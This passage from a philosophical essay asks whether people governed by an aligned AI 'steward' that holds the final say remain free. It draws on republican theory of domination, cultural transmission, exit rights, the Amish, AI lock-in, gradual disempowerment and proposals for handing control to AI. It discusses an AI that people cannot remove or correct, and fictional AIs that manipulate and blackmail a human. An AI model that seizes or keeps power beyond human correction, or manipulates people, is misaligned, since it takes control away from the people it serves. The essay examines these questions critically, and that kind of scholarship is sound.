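This reply works well for strangers in a park, but it is less convincing for a village where everyone knows everyone else and older people remember how a lynching starts. Lovett and Pettit concede that a few masters might find it so easy to join forces that their slave has good reason to fear them. They describe this as a risk that domination will begin, not as domination itself, but the difference would matter little to the slave. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, concludes that republican freedom might be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague for a definite verdict.

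The dispute matters less for Bea than for Ana, because both sides would have to count the steward as having power over Bea. It is a single agent that knows its own strength and needs no accomplices. Even if Ana's neighbours could also overpower her, they would first have to persuade one another, and other neighbours might defend her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that domination comes in degrees. If Simpson is right that everyone suffers some of it, the steward differs from Ana's neighbours in degree, though the difference could be very large.

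Simpson's positive conclusion is more useful to a defender of stewardship. He argues that since we can't escape other people's power, being free must be compatible with relying on their virtue. If Ana can be free because her neighbours are decent, perhaps Bea can be free because her steward is. A critic can reply that if one of Ana's neighbours turns vicious, the others can restrain him, whereas nobody could restrain Bea's steward. But this is an argument about how safe they are, and Bea might be safer than Ana if her steward is reliable enough.

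### Inferior to whom?

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) gives a different explanation of what is wrong with having a kindly master. He thinks our real objection is to standing below another person in a social hierarchy. In *Replies*, he suggests that the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke's account of "systemic domination" is really about inferiority too.

As Pettit reports, Kolodny holds that only individual people can be someone's superiors. He considers it a kind of category mistake to rank a citizen below a collective body such as the state. But a state acts through officials, and citizens can object to being beneath those officials. Kolodny thinks certain conditions can answer this complaint, including that officials act only for impersonal reasons, live under the same laws as everyone else and answer to the citizens, who all have an equal opportunity to influence them.

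Taken literally, Kolodny's view gives Bea no complaint against the steward itself, because it is not a natural person. Government by an AI might even be less objectionable than government by ministers, because no villager would have power over the steward and so none would rank above another. But if a company or a party secretly controlled the steward, Bea would be subject to the people in control.

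Superiors may not have to be natural persons, though. Kolodny limits them to natural persons partly because he thinks it makes no sense to rank a person against a collective, but a steward need not be a collective. It could talk to Bea, remember her birthday and tell her she was wrong. Kolodny traces our dislike of subordination to the pecking orders of other social animals, and people might well feel the same dislike towards a machine that gave them orders. It is harder to say whether that feeling would be justified. Losing to a chess computer doesn't make anyone its social inferior, but a chess computer has no power over matters such as who will teach their children.

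In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. Pettit argues that if Torvald regretted this power and had only goodwill towards her, he would no longer be subordinating her on Kolodny's account, but he would still dominate her. A modest steward might therefore avoid making people feel inferior while giving them no control over it. Kolodny's theory suggests that some of our horror at the kindly master comes from his being a man who ranks above another man, and that part may not carry over to a steward. But the theory does not show that people's lack of control over the steward is harmless.

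### What alignment changes

Simpson observes that "she will not interfere, but she could" seems to describe an unfree person, while "she could interfere, but she will not" seems to describe a free one, though both state the same facts. Many defenders of non-interference think the likelihood of interference is what matters. Laborde's *Being Free, Feeling Free* (2024) offers a republican version of this idea, describing people as unfree when they are subject to a risk of arbitrary interference. Alignment would greatly reduce that risk.

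A steward would still interfere sometimes, because it has the final say and would use it. Whether good aims could make this acceptable depends partly on which of Pettit's definitions we use. In his early work, Pettit called interference arbitrary if nothing forced it to follow the affected people's interests as they saw them. A steward whose design made it follow people's own views of their interests might pass that test. Pettit later required that the people affected control the interference, and a steward could not pass that test without giving up the final say.

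Suppose people in Bea's valley want to be sure that the steward will never close the harbour. They might forbid it in a constitution. In an ordinary country, such a rule works because judges, soldiers and voters are prepared to enforce it. Nobody could enforce it against the steward, so the rule would last only as long as the steward respected it. The rule might also do harm. The online discussion *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* includes the argument that we bind rulers with rules mostly because we can't fully trust them, and that fixed rules always misfire in some cases, so a benevolent superintelligence should be free to do whatever is best. This argument is strong if the only purpose of rules is to protect people from bad rulers. It will appeal to people who regard the state as a service provider, as the blogger Scott Alexander does. But republicans also want a constitution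 to put the people in charge, and trusting a ruler is not enough to do that.

The steward could instead promise to keep the harbour open. A merely kind steward would close it as soon as it judged that closing was better for everyone, but an honest one that had promised would keep it open until the people released it from the promise. Republicans will say that this leaves people as dependent as before, since Lovett and Pettit deny that self-restraint removes domination, however virtuous it is. People would still depend on the steward's honesty, but the promise would give them some control over whether the harbour closed.

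A fixed character might seem better than either, because a steward that could never come to want to harm anyone might not have the power to do so. According to Simpson, Pettit makes an exception for inner limits that disable an agent, as a phobia does. A man paralysed by heights can't threaten to follow you up a cliff. Sparrow says that an AI that merely never wants to hurt us would still dominate us, because it could hurt us if it wanted to. He says we would be free only if its design made it unable to want to, but he doubts that anything with such limits would be a genuine agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents.

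Luck's reply seems right, and it creates a problem for republicans. If a fixed good character counts as a check, a master who was incapable of cruelty would not dominate his slave through any power to be cruel. If it does not count, they need to explain why a phobia should. They can still object that a fixed good character leaves the steward discretion to choose among good options. Bea's steward may be unable to harm her, but it can still decide whether her teacher will be a mountaineer or a ship's cook, because either would be good for her. It would lose that discretion only if its character made it follow the people's decisions, and then it would no longer be a steward.

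Luck also questions whether domination is always bad. He points out that Sparrow's argument would give us a reason to hope there is no God, since nobody could overthrow God either. He imagines that future humans, corrupted by luxury, plan to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. He argues that an AI that could stop them would be better than one that could not, even though it would dominate them. Luck concludes that we should want an optimal amount of freedom instead of the maximum. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents need some dominating power over children because children brought up without it would miss out on intimacy and good care.

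These examples show that domination can be worth accepting, not that the people who accept it are free. The case of the aliens justifies only a power to prevent massacres, and a steward has much more power than that. Parents normally lose their power when their children grow up, as Ana's had by the time she was thirty, but Bea would be subject to the steward all her life.

### Where this leaves Ana and Bea

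Republicans would say that Bea is unfree even though she has never heard of the steward. Pettit holds that someone who learns she was once unknowingly in another's power learns that she was not fully free at the time. Bea's mind is no different from Ana's, but she has a different standing towards the steward, which she has no share in controlling.

This may matter less on its own than the comparison with slavery suggests. A real slave has to worry that his master will fall ill, go bankrupt or lose his temper, so he has reason to flatter him. Sparrow expects people to pander to a friendly AI for similar reasons. But flattering a reliably aligned steward would be pointless, since it would treat Bea just as well if she insulted it. If she knew it was reliably aligned, she would have little reason to fear it. She might even be able to look every other person in the eye, because a steward could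 stop husbands and employers from dominating anyone. Pettit once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of republic he wanted.

Ana's advantage also depends on who governs her valley. If she lives under a dictator, he dominates her, and she may be much worse off than Bea. Most people in history have probably lived under domination. But dictators need soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that subjects could bring a tyrant down by ceasing to serve him. Pettit replies that they can't if they have no plan for acting together. Sometimes they find one, as the East Germans did in 1989. A steward that ran its police and power stations with machines would not need anyone's obedience, so even a united people could not bring it down by refusing to obey.

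## Do people have a hold on their culture that they would lose under a steward?

A culture depends on its members even more than a tyrant depends on soldiers and clerks, because it consists largely of what they do. If everyone in Ana's valley stopped keeping the harvest festival, there would be no festival. People therefore seem to have a hold on their culture even though they didn't choose it. It also dies out unless living people carry it on, other cultures exist beside it, and its members can try to change it or leave. But an ordinary person may have very little of this hold, and a steward might not have to take it away.

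### Everyone teaches and everyone learns

English speakers once used "nice" to mean foolish. They changed its meaning over centuries by talking to each other, without anyone deciding to change it. Similarly, when Ana tells a boy not to interrupt, she is following the valley's manners and also helping, in a small way, to shape them.

Each person has only a tiny influence on what their culture becomes. Suppose a valley has N adults, each with a different way of greeting strangers. Every child copies a random adult, and each later generation does the same. Some greetings die out by chance along the way, until only one is left. No greeting has an advantage, so each of the original adults has a 1/N chance that theirs survives. In a valley of a thousand adults, that is one in a thousand. But the adults' chances add up to 1, because the surviving greeting must have come from one of them.

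Now add a steward with a greeting of its own that it never changes. Each child copies the steward with probability m, and otherwise copies a villager. If u is the share of people who use some other greeting, the average share after t generations is

u(1 − m)^t.

Suppose m is 0.2 and nobody uses the steward's greeting at first. About half the valley will still use an older greeting after three generations, but only a tenth will after ten. Everybody uses the steward's greeting in the end, however small m is, so the villagers have no influence on which greeting the valley ends up with.

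The steward's greeting takes over because the steward teaches without learning. A stubborn grandmother does the same, but she stops when she dies. If the steward instead taught the greeting of a randomly chosen villager, each villager's greeting would again have a 1/N chance of becoming the common one. A steward therefore need not remove this part of people's hold on their culture, but it couldn't improve anything if it only passed on what people already did. Real people would also slow the steward's influence by inventing new greetings, and parents who dislike what the school teaches may work harder to pass on their own ways at home.

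### Ideas that need people to carry them

The people who carry a culture also limit how harmful it can become. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, argues that ideas have always depended on people to survive. A belief spreads only if people remember it and live long enough to teach it to someone else, so a belief that kills its believers tends to die out. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful.

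AI could remove this limit. Machines can write songs and news, choose which ones reach people, and read what other machines have written. An idea that was bad for people could then spread because it suited the machines that copied it or the companies that ran them, without anyone planning it. The paper describes a similar process in the economy and the state, which have served people partly because they needed workers and taxpayers.

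The old limit was never very strict. An idea can make people miserable and still last, as long as enough of them live to pass it on. Foot-binding could last because it did not stop girls from growing up to have children.

It is also hard to say what would count as harm because, as Kulveit and his co-authors admit, culture forms the preferences people use to judge it. People who grew up on machine-made stories might sincerely prefer them to any others. A critic would then need a standard other than approval, such as health or the ability to change one's mind, and people disagree about those standards too.

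*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts the point about hosts but denies that people would lose control of culture. If people still own most of the wealth, AI systems will have to make what people are willing to pay for. Those who get hooked on harmful material will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. An ideology that favoured human extinction might not harm the machines that produced it, but few people would pay for it. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly doubted that the media would evolve towards disempowering people.

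Conceding that culture forms what people want to buy weakens this objection, because whoever produces most of the culture would then influence demand as well as supply. Copying people who flourish is a better safeguard, because it needs only some agreement about who is doing well. But it can be slow. Smoking stayed fashionable for decades after researchers linked it to lung cancer in 1950.

*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* replies to critics who rely on one part of society to keep another in check. They expect the state to regulate the economy, culture to restrain the state, and economic power to shape culture. Each claim is reasonable, but if all three systems are coming to need people less, none can be relied on to keep the others in check. This shows only that the systems might fail together.

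Kulveit and his co-authors worry about a world with nobody in charge, whereas a steward would be in charge. The steward could do the job that human hosts used to do, and do it better, since it could have stopped foot-binding in the first generation. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that refusing to hand control to aligned AI might be a grave mistake.

Under a steward, people would still lose the power that comes from their culture's dependence on them. If nobody is willing to teach at the school in Ana's valley, it closes, whereas Bea's steward could run its school with machines for as long as it liked. But this dependence also means that parts of a culture can be lost when people die. Marie Smith Jones, the last native speaker of the Eyak language, died in Alaska in 2008. A steward could have kept speaking Eyak and taught it to any child who wanted to learn.

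### Many wills and many cultures

People within a culture disagree with one another, and cultures differ. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the blogger Jack Despain Zhou (2026) treats disagreement as a reason to reject any single authority over human life. He argues that every person, society and AI is a coalition of wills that struggle for control. He concludes that people have no "coherent extrapolated volition" for a machine to carry out, using the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Zhou thinks the struggle is often productive, and that a permanent peace would create permanent losers who would be right to reject it.

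Groups can lack a coherent will even when each of their members has one, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose three villagers rank the possible uses of a common field:

- Ilse prefers grazing to an orchard, and an orchard to woodland.
- Jonas prefers an orchard to woodland, and woodland to grazing.
- Karin prefers woodland to grazing, and grazing to an orchard.

Two of the three prefer grazing to an orchard, two prefer an orchard to woodland, and two prefer woodland to grazing. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so a steward trying to find out what the village wanted would get no answer.

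Someone might still be able to govern the village well. A judge can settle a quarrel over a fence without pretending that the neighbours share a will, and a steward could divide the field or change its use every ten years. Permanent losers also aren't always right to object. Slave owners lost for good when slavery ended, and they had no claim to another chance. Zhou's argument is stronger against a steward that takes one side of an open disagreement and makes it final. In an ordinary village, Jonas may lose this year and persuade Karin next year. Under a steward, he would have to persuade the steward, and Karin's support might not help him.

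AI may already be making people's expression more alike. Zhou complains that he now hears the voice of the chatbot Claude in conference slides, YouTube videos and the articles people send him. This is one man's impression, and his essay also contains evidence against it. He found that a recent version of Claude could often identify him from his unpublished essays, or from ten or twelve chat messages. Claude could not have done this if he had come to write like everyone else.

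Experiments support part of his complaint. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals. Some of them had an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. It tended to suggest things like pizza and Christmas, and it saved Americans more effort than it saved Indians. Indians who used it wrote more like Americans, both in what they mentioned and in how they described it.

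In an earlier study, *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser gave some writers of very short stories plot ideas from an AI. Readers thought these stories were better on average, so each writer had a good reason to take the help, but the stories were also more like each other. Using a different AI may not solve the problem. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest to a weaver.

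These results come from small tasks and older models, and they also depend on how companies train and use their models. A person who writes about pizza may still prefer biryani. A steward that cared about variety could suggest biryani to people who ate it, and might encourage more kinds of life than exist now, but each would exist because the steward allowed it. Similarly, a shopper choosing among forty brands owned by one company has a real choice of flavours but can't take her money to a competitor.

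### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that lets people down: *exit*, which means leaving it, and *voice*, which means trying to change it from inside. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave, but if leaving is too easy, people may not bother to complain. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so they no longer pressed the railways to improve.

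Exit and voice can also strengthen each other. In 1989 tens of thousands of East Germans left through Hungary, and their departure encouraged others to march in Leipzig to demand changes.

People can change even very old customs by speaking out against them. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie explains how foot-binding ended in China. Many parents bound their daughters' feet because they thought the girls could not marry otherwise, so no family could safely stop alone. Reformers told people that women elsewhere had natural feet, and set up societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In one rural district, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to almost none in 1919. The parents had some hold on the custom all along, but they could use it only by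 acting together, and earlier generations had lived with the custom for centuries.

Political theorists disagree about whether a right to leave protects people enough from their culture. Chandran Kukathas compares a free society to an archipelago, with many communities living by their own rules in a sea of mutual toleration. According to *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006), he regards leaving as the individual's only fundamental right and holds that any other right either follows from this one or is "granted by the community". He thinks the state should stop a community from holding people against their will, but shouldn't try to make the community more liberal.

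Susan Moller Okin agreed that people must be able to leave, and held that this right must override any right of the group (quoted in Ben-Porath, *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, 2010). But she thought a formal right alone was not enough, and in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) she argued for "realistic" rights of exit. Girls in strict communities often get less schooling than boys, marry earlier and learn to defer to others, so the people with the most reason to leave may be the least able to. By Hirschman's reasoning, they will also have less influence if they stay, because nobody expects them to leave.

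Fagan cites Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindu women in the Netherlands whose husbands abused them. Dutch law allowed them to divorce like anyone else. But their upbringing had taught them to obey their husbands unconditionally, their religion forbade divorce, and their own families might be too ashamed to take them back. For some, being a wife was so much a part of who they were that leaving meant becoming a different person. Kukathas would reply that people's freedom depends on whether they may act on their preferences, whatever those are. That is a reasonable account of what the law should permit, but we learn little from it about how much hold these women had on their culture.

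Making exit easier can also damage the culture people might leave. Ben-Porath discusses a polygamous Mormon sect that drove out some of its young men, because its marriage system needed fewer men than women. Others left by choice. Many of these "lost boys" struggled with unemployment and drugs, and their experience may have discouraged others from following them. The authorities later removed 439 children and young women from the sect's ranch in Texas after allegations of abuse, against the stated wishes of some of the women. Ben-Porath would rather offer "entrance paths" that help adults who leave such communities find work, friends and a place in civic life, as some countries do for immigrants. These would answer Fagan's question, "exit into what?", without requiring the state to redesign the community.

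### The Amish

The Amish are a useful test because they ask their young people to choose whether to join the church, which they do by being baptised, usually in their late teens or early twenties. Those who decide against it can generally still see their families, but people who leave after baptism may face shunning, in which church members avoid eating or doing business with them.

According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), 85 per cent or more of Amish children join the church. There were about 421,200 Amish in North America in 2026, almost a third more than in 2017. Families have five or more children on average. With five children per couple, and ignoring early deaths and people who never marry, the church would keep its size if only two children in five stayed. It could therefore lose many more people without shrinking, which may make the threat of leaving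 less effective at changing it.

The high rate of joining could mean that young people like Amish life or that they find it hard to leave. Differences between communities suggest that the difficulty of leaving matters. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* relays findings that fewer than 6 per cent of children from the most traditional families leave, compared with about half from the most progressive ones. The researcher Donald Kraybill explains that traditional families live in more secluded places, where the outside world can seem distant and frightening. Children from progressive families have a smaller change to make, since some similar churches even allow cars. But families who were never very committed may also have moved to the progressive churches. And contact with the outside world doesn't always draw people away. In one Ohio settlement, the proportion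 of children who left the church fell from about 30 per cent to 5 per cent over four decades of births, even though most men there now work for wages instead of farming.

Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and a court fined three Amish fathers five dollars each for breaking that law. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the Supreme Court let Amish children leave after the eighth grade. It gave great weight to the parents' religious freedom and to the long success of the Amish as a self-sufficient community. It thought one or two more years of school would do little to prepare a child for modern life, compared with the harm they might do to the Amish way of life.

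Justice William Douglas objected that nobody had asked most of the children. Only Frieda Yoder had testified that she shared her parents' religious objection. Douglas wrote that a child who wanted to become a pianist or an astronaut would have to break from the Amish tradition. In *Culture Constrains*, Janet Halley makes a more general point against groups that say they only want protection from outsiders. She argues that being raised in a culture shapes a child, so a rule that keeps outsiders away also affects what insiders can come to want.

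Even so, an Amish woman of twenty has more opportunity to leave her culture than many people do. She has to decide whether to stay, and the society she might join is a short drive away. The elders don't control that society's police, schools or employers, so she doesn't need the elders' permission to leave.

Exit from a steward would depend on how far its power reached. Bea could leave one that governed a single valley by moving to the next, but if it governed everywhere, she could change her job, religion and country and still live under it. She would have plenty of opportunity for voice, because the steward could listen to every complaint and answer it patiently, which few village councils do. But it would have no reason to fear her leaving, so her complaints would affect only its judgement.

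### How long could it last?

Cultures also loosen their hold on people by changing. Medieval church councils condemned lending at interest, which the Catholic Church now allows. In 1965 the Church endorsed the religious freedom that nineteenth-century popes had denounced. Jewish worship centred on animal sacrifice until the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE, and it then turned to prayer and study. Both religions are among the most durable institutions in history, and their leaders often tried hard to keep them as they were. They changed anyway because leaders die, their successors read old texts differently, and wars and inventions create new problems.

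A society is in *lock-in* when its people can no longer change its values or institutions. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could allow lock-in to last for millions of years or more. A ruling institution could store an exact description of its goals and build AI systems that would not age or stop pursuing them.

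Digital storage makes the first step fairly easy. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of every digit and regularly corrects any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of failing between checks, and failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail between checks is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance that a majority fail is about one in a hundred million.

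People can keep the exact words of a constitution and still change how they interpret them. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that an institution could guard against this by also storing the minds that interpret the text. If its AI systems seemed to be drifting, it could restore and consult an early copy. The institution would still need to be strong enough to defeat any rivals and survive natural disasters. They argue only that all this is technically feasible.

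In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this century may be the most important in history, and describes his own main discussion of it as rather hand-wavy. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* is more confident, and treats institutions enforced by advanced AI as one of several fairly likely developments whose effects could last extremely long. But even a steward that lasted three centuries, rather than millions of years, could concern Bea, because it would outlast everyone she could ever meet.

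An aligned steward would have good reason not to freeze people's customs, since it might be wrong about what is good for them. It could let languages, religions and laws change as freely as they do now, or more freely. But if it had the final say, people could not remove it unless it agreed to step down, so they could change everything except who decides what they may change. A dictator's subjects may be just as powerless for a time, but they can expect to outlive him or his heirs.

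### A hold by permission

A defender of stewardship can point out that Ana has little hold on her culture. If she tries to revive the valley's old dialect, she will probably fail. To leave, she needs savings and somewhere to live. If she hates a local custom, she may never learn that half her neighbours secretly hate it too.

A steward could teach every child about other ways of life. It could find a home and a job for anyone who left, and introduce them to people they would like. It could keep small languages alive. It could also tell parents who disliked a custom how many others felt the same, so that they could give it up together, as the Chinese parents did, without waiting for centuries. Bea might then have more influence over her way of life than Ana has, and a better chance of escaping it. This seems right, so critics can't base their case on the idea that villagers freely choose their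 own customs.

But Bea would have this influence by the steward's permission. A tenant whose generous landlord lets her knock down walls has more control over her house, on most days, than a homeowner who needs the council's consent for a new window. If she and the landlord disagree about whether the permission should continue, though, the landlord decides, because the house isn't hers. An aligned steward would withdraw a permission only if it thought this was better for people, so people would lose their hold on their culture just when they wanted to use it against the steward's judgement.

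The defender can answer that any hold people have on their culture depends on other people. An Amish girl who leaves needs a driver to take her, an employer to hire her and a police force that won't drag her back. This is true, but these people do not all answer to the church she is leaving. Kukathas wanted people to have the right to leave whether or not their community recognised it. That is possible on his islands because someone outside the community can protect the person who leaves. If a steward had power over every island, nobody outside its power could offer that protection, so even the right to leave would depend on the steward granting it.

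The greeting example shows a similar difference. Each villager had almost no influence on the result, but together they determined it. A critic of stewardship can say that Ana shares in this joint power even if she never uses it. The girls whose parents bound their feet might reply that a power people took so long to use was worth very little to them. If all that matters is what happens to each person, they have a strong case for the steward. If it also matters that the people of a place can together make the final decision about how they live, Ana shares in a power that Bea lacks. If everyone in Ana's valley tired of the harvest festival, it would end that autumn. Bea's neighbours could stop going too, but the steward could raise their children to want it back.

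## Which forms of stewardship would be most like a culture?

A steward has the final say, but it could use that power every day or only when someone is about to start a war. The definition doesn't require it to care about harvest festivals. A steward that raises children to want a particular festival is much less like a culture than one that leaves the valley's customs alone.

How much a steward resembles a culture depends on five features: whether anyone plans people's values, how far the steward foresees and uses its effects on people's wants, whether anyone checks its power, whether people can change the order they live under, and whether they can leave it.

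### Alexander's defence of handover

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander defended handover in the essay *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander distinguishes two views that critics tend to confuse. *Successionism* is the view that AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. *Handoverism*, which Alexander finds plausible, is the view that people should keep putting their own interests first, but that aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best.

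He argues in part that the state is a service provider. People want safe streets and fair courts much as they want clean water, and if machines can supply these better than officials, he sees no deep reason to keep the officials. This is persuasive for many state functions, such as renewing passports, because few people would feel less free if a machine performed them.

Alexander's five proposals, from weakest to strongest, are Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Teslo reports that in "God", people would build a godlike AI, become convinced that it was fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

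The service-provider view doesn't support this last proposal very well. A service provider does what its customers ask, and they can usually dismiss it. A patient may tell her surgeon to do whatever he thinks best, but she can still leave before the anaesthetic. People who asked a godlike AI to arrange the world would be giving an order they could not take back. Teslo also doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. The steward in Bea's story is stipulated to be aligned, but real people would have to decide beforehand whether to trust it.

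### Background rules

Yudkowsky described a more restrained superintelligence in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He noted that judges generally follow precedent, even when a different ruling would be slightly better in the case before them, because people can't make plans unless they know what the law will be. He suggested that a superintelligence could similarly set the background rules of people's world and then leave them to live by their own efforts. It might make it impossible for anyone to die in an accident, which people would rely on as they now rely on gravity, but it would not find each of them the right job or husband.

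A steward of this kind would still foresee the effects of its rules, but it would have far less power to select what people want. Suppose that for each of a thousand children, there is one teacher who would make her stay in the valley and another who would make her leave. A steward that picks a teacher for each child separately can bring about any of the 2^1000 possible patterns of staying and leaving. If it may choose only once, from eight sets of general rules, it can bring about at most eight. It could still pick rules under which Bea will stay, but it would have to accept their effects on the other 999 children.

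This depends on the rules being general. A rule that every girl born in the last house by the harbour on 4 March must be taught by a mountaineer applies only to Bea, so it is a decision about her. Even general rules can be oppressive, though. Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* that people who obey general rules, made without regard to their effect on particular people, are not subject to another person's will. But Ronald Hamowy replied that a law requiring everybody to follow one religion could be perfectly general.

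It also matters whether people would know where the rules came from. If the steward let them think that its rules were laws of nature, it would be copying Emile's tutor, who disguised his decisions as facts about the world. People who were told the truth would know that somebody had made the rules and could make others.

A steward might confine itself even more narrowly, to preventing violence, theft and fraud. The nineteenth-century socialist Ferdinand Lassalle mocked a state with only these duties as a night watchman. Under a night-watchman steward, people could teach their children whatever they liked. But the steward would have to decide what counts as violence, which is not always obvious, as with foot-binding. It would also have to stop people from building an AI that could overpower it, or it would soon lose the final say. A ban on such research might restrict people much more than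 a ban on theft.

### Moral police

Price and Vold's guides would hold people to good values as well as keep the peace, and do it so skilfully that nobody noticed the constraints. Since people often fall short of their own standards, a steward might think it was only helping people meet them. If the people of a valley say that cruelty to animals is wrong but buy meat from farms where pigs can't turn round, the steward could arrange for those farms to fail.

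That seems more respectful than imposing foreign values, and the pigs would certainly benefit. But people sometimes learn that their standards are wrong by failing to live up to them. A man who believes he should never disobey his father, but keeps disobeying him, may eventually conclude that his father has no right to so much obedience. A guide that removed every temptation to disobey would keep him from finding this out. When people disagree, it would also have to decide whose standards to enforce, giving one side the kind of permanent victory that Zhou objects to.

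Visible policing threatens autonomy less than invisible policing does. Someone who runs into a fence can complain about it, climb it or ask why it is there, but she has no reason to do any of this if the steward has arranged her life so that she never walks in that direction.

### The Minds of the Culture

The best-known fictional stewards are the Minds in Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich galactic society. Minds are AIs that run the Culture's giant ships and artificial worlds. Its human citizens live for centuries, don't need to work, and can change their bodies largely as they please. They vote on large questions, including whether to go to war, and they can leave. When the Culture did go to war, a large faction that disagreed broke away.

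The Minds do not always treat people so gently. In *The Player of Games* (1988), they want a bored games player called Gurgeh to take part in a contest that may bring down a cruel empire. A drone tempts him to cheat in a game, then blackmails him into going. The drone turns out to have been part of the plan from the start. The empire deserves to fall, and Gurgeh arguably gains from the journey, but the Minds' agents have manipulated him by any ordinary standard.

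Minds also restrain one another. In *Excession* (1996), other Minds shun a ship because it reads people's thoughts without permission. Shunning is a real check, rather like the disapproval of neighbours in a village, but the people whose thoughts could be read have little part in it. If every Mind came to think reading thoughts was harmless, the humans could not stop them.

Yudkowsky objected to the Culture for a different reason in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). He thought its humans were no longer the main characters in their own story, because far more capable beings did everything that mattered. This was one of his reasons for not wanting the first superintelligence to be a person. A superintelligence that people experienced as part of the background might leave them more to do than one that talked and joked with them and outshone them.

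Most people have never been main characters on a galactic scale, and chess players have kept playing since computers began to beat them. Ana doesn't need to be the best teacher in the world for her pupils to matter to her, so Yudkowsky's objection seems weaker for her than for someone who hopes to cure a disease. But if the steward could always teach her pupils better, she might start to wonder whether she was depriving them of better lessons.

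The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer compares an aligned superintelligence to humans who are aligned to ants. People who sincerely wanted what was good for ants might leave out sugar and keep anteaters away. They would also decide where to build roads, for reasons no ant could follow. Nobody would call this tyranny, mostly because ants don't have views about roads or about who should plan them. People do have such views, and they could understand that they had lost their say even if they couldn't follow a steward's reasons.

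### Influence without the final say

An AI can affect a culture without being a steward. The philosopher Will MacAskill, of Forethought, argues that the character companies give their AI systems will influence society. If millions of people ask the same system about their quarrels with their parents, its tendency to recommend patience or plain speaking may make a difference, even if no single conversation has much effect. The system is also a little like the steward with the unchanging greeting in Ana's valley, because it may talk to everybody while learning little from any one of them.

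People can ignore an AI's advice, use a competitor's system or ask a friend, and a legislature can regulate the company that runs the AI. As long as these remain real possibilities, people have not handed over control, and the AI is one influence among many.

The table compares these arrangements with Ana's culture and Bea's steward. It assumes that every steward works as described and keeps to its limits.

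| Arrangement | Are people's values planned? | Are effects on wants foreseen and used? | Is power checked? | Can people change the order? | Can they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's culture | Partly, by many people with different aims | Very little | Yes, unevenly, by other people | Yes, but slowly and only together | Usually, at some cost |
| Widely used AI advisers | Partly, by companies | To some extent | Yes, by laws, rivals and users | Yes | Yes, though the advice still affects their neighbours |
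| Night watchman | No | Foreseen but hardly used | No | Yes, apart from its few bans | They can leave any community, but not the watchman |
| Yudkowsky's background rules | Only through general rules | Foreseen and used when it sets the rules | No | Yes, apart from the rules | They can leave any community, but not the rules |
| Banks's Minds | Partly | Sometimes, and sometimes secretly | By other Minds | Partly, by voting | Yes |
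| Price and Vold's guides | Yes | Yes | No | Only within approved values | Only if somewhere has no guides |
| Bea's steward | Yes | Yes | No | Only by its permission | Yes, if it governs only her valley |
| Alexander's "God" | If it sees fit | If it sees fit | No | If it sees fit | If it sees fit |

The night watchman comes closest to conditioning people as a culture does, because it leaves most of the conditioning to the people themselves. The Minds come closest in other respects, since there are many of them and people can leave. One could try to combine the two by having several stewards, each limited to a few general rules within its own territory. Someone who disliked one steward's rules could move, as French Protestants did when they fled to Prussia and the Netherlands in the seventeenth century.

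That arrangement would be safer than a single steward, though perhaps not for long. The rulers of Prussia and France were rivals, and Prussia wanted skilled immigrants. But stewards that all aimed at people's good and didn't need immigrants would have little reason to compete. If they agreed to close a border, the people on either side couldn't reopen it.

A reader commenting in Forethought's newsletter raises a related worry about giving AIs political power. States and companies can rewrite the AI systems they control far more thoroughly than anyone can rewrite a person, so whoever controls the systems could capture every institution they help run. A parliament of AI models would offer no protection if a conspiracy could manipulate all its members. An aligned steward would, by definition, resist capture. But designers who have several AIs check one another need to know that the AIs are actually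 independent, which giving them different names and seats doesn't establish.

### The dispute of late 2026

Alexander's essay appeared while people in the AI industry were arguing publicly about handover. The dispute was over who would have authority and whether anybody had agreed to it, and hardly anyone complained that AI would condition people.

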